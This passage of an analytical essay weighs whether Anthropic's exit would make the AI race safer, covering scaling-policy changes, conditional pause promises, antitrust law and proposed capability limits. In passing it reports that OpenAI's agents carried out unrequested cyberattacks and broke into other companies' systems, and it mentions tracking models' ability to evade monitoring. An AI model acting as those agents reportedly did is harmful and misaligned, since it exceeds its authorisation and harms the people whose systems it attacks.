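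This history weakens the claim that AI was coming anyway. Google had invented the Transformer, the design these models are built on, but its leaders had turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. Chinese companies had the talent but, according to Hao, would not have spent a billion dollars on an idea nobody had shown could make money. Without OpenAI, the boom might have come years later. The opposing view is that once computing power became cheap enough, a useful chatbot was bound to appear and set off the same rush.

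Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Releasing it then might have set off the AI rush several months before ChatGPT did. Anthropic's defenders can fairly count this as restraint, though critics can reply that the company has since competed fully and that rivals have had to match each better model it released.

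Whether GPT-3 counts against Anthropic depends on the baseline. GPT-3 would still exist if the company had never been founded in 2021, but the whole AI boom might have been delayed if its founders had left the field in 2018. A critic who blames Anthropic for GPT-3 is judging what a group of people did over their careers. Someone deciding whether to close the company today should ignore that history.

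Its effect since 2021 is a factual question, but it is hard to answer. Hill and Stein could compare scientists working on thousands of proteins, some of which attracted more competition than others, but there is only one race to build advanced AI. Nobody can observe how quickly OpenAI and Google would have moved with one fewer rival.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic or respond to governments?

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt a safety practice to keep up once they notice that it attracts employees and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is a plausible way for good practices to spread, but the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has a stake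 in the answer.

The strongest example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023. It listed dangerous abilities that future models might have and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic says in its own review that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that the idea then influenced laws in California and New York and a European code of practice. In an outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI agrees that these frameworks became a foundation for regulation.

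The order of events is consistent with other companies imitating Anthropic, but governments were also pressing them. Before a summit on AI safety in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI released its framework that December, and Google DeepMind released one in May 2024, just before another summit at which 16 companies promised to have such frameworks. An outside organisation that tests AI models, now called METR, had also been promoting the idea. Without Anthropic, companies might have adopted these frameworks a little later, or in a weaker form.

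The same problem came up in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. On the 29th, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But the other companies could have signed for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's promise. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed a letter calling for help in slowing AI development, and the accord came from the White House.

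Companies can also copy one another's weaker practices. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In 2026, Anthropic made its policy depend more on what its rivals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work over the long term.

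Once a law requires a practice, the practice no longer depends much on whoever introduced it. California's law now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so they would still have to do so if Anthropic closed. Anthropic may deserve credit for helping to establish the practice, but that is not a reason for the company to stay open.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. It explained that the old policy had aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In the new policy, the company says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations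 for the whole industry.

Its reason is a comparison like the one A's directors made. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

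Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until it can do the same. The first promise does not apply in a close race. The second depends on what competitors do, so if every company made only this promise, none would have to go first.

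Defenders can say that the change makes the policy more honest, since a pause that handed the lead to a careless rival would help nobody. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. That could damage the race to the top, because rivals have less reason to match a promise that is hard to keep if they doubt Anthropic will keep it.

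Part of this dispute is about facts. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, but the total risk still falls somewhat. The model leaves out two assumptions behind Anthropic's argument, that the company does safety work its rivals would not do and that it could not continue this work after falling behind. If both are true, a pause could increase the risk. If other labs would do most of the work anyway, even a pause by one company would probably help a little.

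### Without the three leaders

If OpenAI and Google DeepMind disappeared along with Anthropic, the answer would depend on how quickly other developers could replace them. In late 2026, the best models from those developers, many of them Chinese, were some months behind, so removing all three companies would seem to gain the world only those months.

A follower's distance from the leader shows how quickly it can copy, not how quickly it could discover things alone. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that models improved greatly if they reasoned at length before answering, many other companies invested heavily in the same method. Researchers elsewhere had already been experimenting with it, but on a much smaller scale. Some people who want the three leading companies to stop have guessed that human-level AI would take five to ten years longer without them.

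The guess probably fits a world in which the three never existed better than one in which they closed now. If they closed now, their published methods would remain, investors would still know how profitable AI can be, and thousands of experienced researchers would be looking for work. The companies that hired them might progress nearly as fast as the three do today. If those companies also took less care, the world would gain some time but lose some safety.

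At this level, Amodei's argument about authoritarian states becomes relevant. He argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. This is a poor argument for Anthropic's individual impact, because if only Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of their Chinese rivals. It is a much better argument against closing all the leading American companies while Chinese ones continue. Its strength still depends on how much the Chinese companies rely on American research, since they might also slow down without anyone to copy.

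### Without any developer

If nobody built advanced AI, the world would avoid its dangers but lose its benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He heads a company that sells AI, but even much smaller benefits than he forecasts would be enormous. Few of them would count as Anthropic's individual impact, because other developers would probably produce most of them at nearly the same time anyway.

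A world that never develops AI is harder to imagine than one that develops it later. Delay could also cause deaths by postponing cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years afterwards. Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year by curing diseases. A one-year delay would then lead to 10 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, 800 times as many. Counting only these deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800.

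In Gan's model, a common pace would add 51 months and reduce the risk by 69 percentage points. If each year of delay means 10 million lives lost, a reduction of about 0.5 points would justify those 51 months. Someone who thinks the entire risk is smaller than that would reject such a long delay. Counting future generations would make delay easier to justify, while counting faster economic growth would make it harder. People who disagree about the delay mostly disagree about the size of the risk, and they can accept the same baseline.

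### Which disputes are about facts?

If both sides agreed on the value of every possible world, as in the table for firms A, B and C, and still disagreed, their dispute would be about which worlds to compare. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that a few companies racing for customers and investors with little regulation are likely to produce the worst outcomes. He also points out that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Karpf is comparing the present industry with a regulated one, while Amodei is comparing it with the same race without Anthropic, so both could be right.

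The same applies to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then left the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". That accusation could be true even if OpenAI would gamble more recklessly without Anthropic, so neither claim refutes the other. Defenders are right that a world without Anthropic would still contain OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a critic can't show that Anthropic's individual impact is negative by comparing the present with a world that has no advanced AI.

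A more troublesome dispute is about how careful Anthropic will be. Its share offering will give more investors a stake in its success. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also says its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei wrote in September that this process could outrun people's ability to control it and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In November he proposed legal limits on its speed and announced that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps.

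Critics think the business plan is a better guide to what Anthropic will do under pressure. Defenders point to the revenue and commercial lead that Amodei says the company has given up for safety. The claim that Anthropic makes the race safer depends on who is right, because firm A's individual impact of +4 rests on the assumption that A really was more careful than B and C.

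## Could one company's exit help to end the race?

Suppose firm A is more careful than B and C, so that closing it would lower the value of the world from −20 to −24. Both figures assume that the remaining firms keep racing to the end. If A's exit also changed the chance that the race would stop early, −24 would be the wrong value for a world without A. Individual impact should include such effects, because B and C are free to respond to A's departure. But people who estimate it usually picture the rivals taking over A's customers next month, and rarely ask how the exit would affect a negotiation or a court case two years later.

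### One fewer to stop

Some people who want the AI race to end argue that Anthropic's exit would help even if it is the most careful of the three leading developers. The race ends only when two of the three have dropped out, so once Anthropic has left, only one more has to. Stopping one company is easier than stopping two, so Anthropic's exit would make an end to the race more likely. People who reply that OpenAI and Google would carry on regardless assume that nobody will do anything else about the race after Anthropic leaves.

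The argument came up in a 2026 online discussion that began with takeovers. The person who started the discussion thought humanity would be no safer if OpenAI took over Anthropic, partly because other companies would keep racing. But the same person thought humanity would be safer if Google's parent company, Alphabet, took over both, because Alphabet has less commercial need for rapid advances and far less competition would remain.

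Others replied that the surviving companies might grow faster with one fewer rival and become harder to stop. One pointed out that an outside force could more easily close a hundred companies with one employee each than one company with a hundred employees. Another doubted that closing two companies one at a time is any easier than closing both together.

Who is right depends on how the race would end. If a court or a legislature ends it, A's exit helps little, because an order can cover three companies as easily as two, and B and C would have more money to fight it. If the companies end it by agreement, A's exit helps more, because only one pair of companies has to trust each other instead of three. Each of two equal rivals also has a one in two chance of winning instead of one in three, so it gains more by making the prize safe. In Gan's model, two equally careful labs are much less likely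 to cause a catastrophe than three, even without an agreement.

The order of departure matters too. If A leaves first, the value falls from −20 to −24, and rises to 4 only if B or C follows. If B leaves first, the value rises to −10, and then to 10 if C follows. The argument about successive exits therefore supports B's exit more strongly than A's, but A's owners control only A. If neither rival would ever leave while A stayed, A's exit would be worthwhile if the chance of another firm following were above one in seven, since −24 + 28/7 = −20.

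Someone estimating the chance that one company's exit would help to end the race should not confuse what the exit causes with what it is evidence of. If the American government forced Anthropic to close, it would probably be willing to force OpenAI to close too, so the two exits would tend to happen together. But the government's willingness would cause both. If Anthropic closed because of a fraud or a fire, OpenAI would be no more likely to close than before.

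### Staying or leaving

Short of closing, the firms might agree to slow down. Let p be the chance of a slowdown if A stays and q the chance if A leaves. Suppose a slowdown produces a world worth 12 in either case. Then the expected values are

staying: −20(1 − p) + 12p = −20 + 32p
leaving: −24(1 − q) + 12q = −24 + 36q

and leaving is better if

q > (1 + 8p) / 9.

Whatever p is, leaving has to reduce the chance that the race continues by more than a ninth. If p is 10 percent, q has to exceed 20 percent, so the chance that the race continues has to fall from 90 percent to less than 80. If a slowdown is impossible while A stays, q has to exceed about 11 percent, and if p is 50 percent, q has to exceed about 56 percent.

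The required change is fairly small because a slowdown is worth 32 more than the race, while A's care makes its presence worth only 4 if the race continues. Even if the estimate of +4 is exactly right, A's directors can learn little from it about whether to leave.

If A is the firm most willing to slow down, B and C may be less likely to reach an agreement after it leaves (q) than if it stays (p). Suppose p is 15 percent and q is 10 percent. Staying is then worth −15.2 and leaving −20.4, and more than a quarter of the 5.2 difference comes from the lower chance of an agreement.

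Nobody can measure these chances, and guesses vary. In another online discussion, one person put the chance that Anthropic could have coordinated with OpenAI and Google, if it had really tried, at about 10 percent, and another at 1 or 2 percent. With p at 2 percent, leaving would be better if q were above about 13 percent. So someone who thinks an agreement is nearly hopeless while Anthropic stays needs less evidence that leaving would help, but still has to explain why leaving would raise the chance of an agreement by about 11 percentage points.

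The value of 12 overstates the case for leaving. B and C are worth 4 each alone, so even without a race or any overlap between them, they would be worth only 8 together. If a slowdown without A is worth 8, q would have to exceed 22.5 percent instead of 20. A slowdown would also be worth less if nobody used the time well. Amodei thinks that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If A did a large share of the useful safety research, the same delay would achieve less without A.

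### Raising the chance from inside

A company that stays can try to make a slowdown more likely. If A's efforts raised p from 10 to 15 percent, the expected value of the world would rise by 1.6, and leaving would be better only if q exceeded about 24 percent.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would do as Anthropic had promised and admit outside evaluators to check whether it kept its word. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

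Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have expected the delay to ruin the company.

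OpenAI had paused model training that summer after its own agents broke into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leading developers can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks. It is less clear whether one could do so for a year, because its rivals might release several better models in that time.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example leads its rivals to copy some of its safety practices but also to hurry to match its models. He considers those practices "still woefully inadequate", so he thinks the copying doesn't make up for the hurry. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei partly accepts.

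So A has options between leading and closing. It could keep its customers, publish its safety research and lobby for laws while letting B or C release the most capable model. That would preserve much of its influence and put less pressure on the others. It could also stop building frontier models and continue as a research and lobbying group, in which case q would fall by less than if A vanished. Each option needs its own estimate. If A lagged, it would have less money for safety research and might lose the staff who give it influence, so the directors can't assume that it would reduce the harm it does without also losing some of the good.

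### "We stop if they stop"

In the earlier example, the value fell from −20 to −22 when one firm slowed down alone and rose to 12 when all three did. A firm that simply promises to slow down therefore takes a risk, much as Whiff does by pushing the button without knowing whether Poof will.

A conditional commitment removes most of this risk. Suppose A announces, "We will slow down as soon as B and C have made this same promise." If B refuses, nobody slows down and the value stays at −20. If all three make the promise, it takes effect for everyone at once and the value rises to 12. A can reasonably make this promise even if it thinks B is very unlikely to join, because A loses almost nothing if the attempt fails.

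The exact wording matters. If each firm says instead, "We will slow down once the others have slowed down", all three can keep racing forever without breaking their word, because none of them has to move first. Each firm's condition has to be that the others have made their promises, not that they have already slowed down, and it needs a date on which everyone starts.

The promise also has to specify who "the others" are. If it requires every AI developer in the world to join, it will probably never take effect. If it requires only three American companies, it may take effect but leave others free to catch up. As a compromise, the promise might take effect at a threshold, such as when developers with 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier models have joined. But a developer with 5 percent could then hold out, hoping that the others would reach the threshold without it.

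A firm might also make the promise and secretly carry on. If A slowed down while B cheated, the outcome could be as bad as if A had slowed down alone. This is why Amodei puts evaluators first. Without a way to check, each firm must estimate the chance that its rivals are lying, and the conditional promise becomes nearly as risky as an unconditional one.

A pause can also depend on how dangerous a model is instead of on what rivals do. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers coordinate their pauses using tests for dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous abilities. Such a rule gives companies less to argue about in advance, since a company that expects its models to pass expects to lose nothing by agreeing. However, all the companies would have an interest in tests that are easy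 to pass.

### Is it really a race?

Axios describes a slowdown as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". If it is one, as the students' choice about TikTok was, each firm would do better by hurrying even if the others slowed down, so a promise to slow down would hold only if somebody enforced it. But each firm might prefer to slow down as long as the others did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. The firms would then need only assurance that the others would slow down too, and the conditional promise could work with little enforcement.

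Some critics doubt that hurrying is in the firms' interest even when everyone else hurries. Shoppers may run to a shop because they see others running, although there is plenty of stock for all. Similarly, the speed at which companies build AI shows only that they believe the prize is worth racing for, and they may be wrong. They may underestimate the danger to themselves, overestimate how far the winner could dominate everyone else, or overlook the possibility of cooperating.

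Developing a new technology first has usually not brought lasting power. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of electricity in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison became rich from it, but his family gained no lasting power, and all developed countries now have electricity. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thought that AI was more like the stealth bomber, where a country that is behind has slightly worse aircraft. He made an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which AI that improves itself turns a lead of a few months into an enormous one overnight. But nobody would have time to correct the AI's faults as it improved, so the winner would probably lose control of it.

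*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) makes a similar argument about the United States and China. It argues that there is no finish line, and that a leader who speeds up may speed up its competitors too, because knowledge of AI spreads so easily. Four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

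Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. But they argue that those industries depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while discoveries in AI spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

The best objection to both essays is that Alexander's exception may now be starting to apply. Alexander was writing before GPT-5 existed and doubted that the methods of the time would lead to a fast takeoff. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Arbel and Tokson had argued in May that even then, a lead would last only if the improvements were exponential, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would probably prevent this. Amodei's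 observation makes their assumption of ordinary diminishing returns less safe to rely on. It doesn't refute their argument, because he describes the acceleration as industry-wide, and if every leading company speeds up together, none of them necessarily gets further ahead.

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better model this winter may matter little to the balance of power between nations, but it matters a great deal to the companies' revenue and ability to raise money. Leading an industry can make people rich, as it did Edison and Henry Ford. A company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power may also be unable to survive a year in third place. Executives and investors can therefore have reason to race even if their country doesn't.

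If knowledge spreads as easily as Arbel and Tokson think, a leading company's exit would slow its followers more than you would expect from its market share, because they would have less to copy. That supports the case for leaving if A is ahead, but much less if A is behind, because B and C would have had little to learn from it.

### Acting on several companies at once

In 2026, companies, their employees, governments and critics all tried ways of slowing or governing the whole field that did not depend on any one company leaving. They differed a good deal in whom they would bind:

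| Date in 2026 | Attempt | Whom it would bind | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Statement by employees of AI companies | Nobody; it asks the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI | Staff of SpaceX's AI business, xAI |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six American companies, by a promise | Chinese developers |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, by a promise | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
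| 12 November | Lawsuit in San Francisco | Five American developers, if the plaintiffs win | Developers the suit does not name, including Chinese ones |
| 30 November | OpenAI's proposal for shared limits | Any developer that adopts the limits | Any developer that declines |

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the development of AI that automates AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By one tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

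The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports an AI policy specialist's view that many signers did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. In terms of the calculation, they were trying to raise p. They could do this because they worked at the companies. The same statement from 1,224 people who had resigned might have been more dramatic, but it would not have shown that the companies' own leaders wanted help.

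The heads of the three leading developers have each also proposed a regulator. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates American aviation, that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman suggests an international forum led by the United States, which would use access to advanced models and markets to make countries and companies comply. Amodei's agency would have the most power from the start, while Altman's forum has the clearest way to reach developers abroad.

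The White House accord brought in xAI, the company missing from the July statement. But Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord is one page long and that President Trump called it only "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, which could help companies check one another's promises, but it does not set a pace.

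The Paris Call states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Its signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn one another about serious incidents. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so Google and Meta could have gone on racing even if they had signed it.

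### Two lawsuits that pull in opposite directions

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups filed a single lawsuit asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unfair business practices and opens with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that, a day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

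Suing all five companies avoids a weakness of suing one. If a judge stopped only Anthropic, the other four could take its customers, and Anthropic could fairly say that the order had made little difference or done harm. These plaintiffs can bring most of the leading AI developers before a Californian court, whereas Urgenda could not bring every state before a Dutch one.

The plaintiffs object that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable. The five together would have a much weaker argument that development is inevitable than any one of them would alone, though they could still point to Chinese developers. The plaintiffs would then have to show that a freeze in California would do more good than the delay alone, or persuade the judge that the law doesn't require this comparison.

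A freeze would also differ from closing the companies, because they could keep selling their existing models, at least if the judge granted only what the plaintiffs asked for. In the example, the result might be closer to the 12 of an unhurried field than to the 0 of a world without any of the firms. But a freeze that lasted for years would lose much of the value of the 12, because the firms in the unhurried field were still making progress at their own pace.

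In September, another lawsuit accused the companies of the opposite. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the antitrust suit alleged that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. The suit became public nine days after Amodei published his three-step plan. Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had both responded favourably to the plan. Rivals who praise the same proposal have not necessarily agreed to anything, and a court would need evidence that they had.

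American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers usually pay more for less as a result. Such agreements are hard to defend on safety grounds. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. But in a race that endangers bystanders, the public may need competitors to act together.

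A company can usually slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, but slowing down alone may make things worse. The conditional promise avoids that danger, but "we will slow down if you do" closely resembles an offer to restrict output together. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Mowshowitz records that an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement also mentioned antitrust. A law that limited every developer's pace would solve the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with one another.

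A's exit would not remove this obstacle. B and C would still be competitors, and an agreement between two firms that supply nearly the whole market would look at least as suspicious as one among three.

### What would a limit measure?

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. It also defends competition, which it credits with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and the company wants to keep competing within those limits.

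OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested how such a ceiling might work. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each lab would adopt common limits and promise not to cross the next one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Because each lab would adopt them individually, the scheme might raise fewer antitrust problems than a contract, though a court could still ask whether the labs had really decided separately.

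Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it practises solving problems and writing code.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's examples. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

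A company could also change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. If companies could not do more pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this shift could make AI more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which AI misbehaved.

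Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder for one company to check at another. Loss is easier to check because it is a single number from a fairly standard calculation. The scores of 137 and 149 come from a test that Anthropic runs itself, and OpenAI would hardly let a competitor's private test decide when it had to stop.
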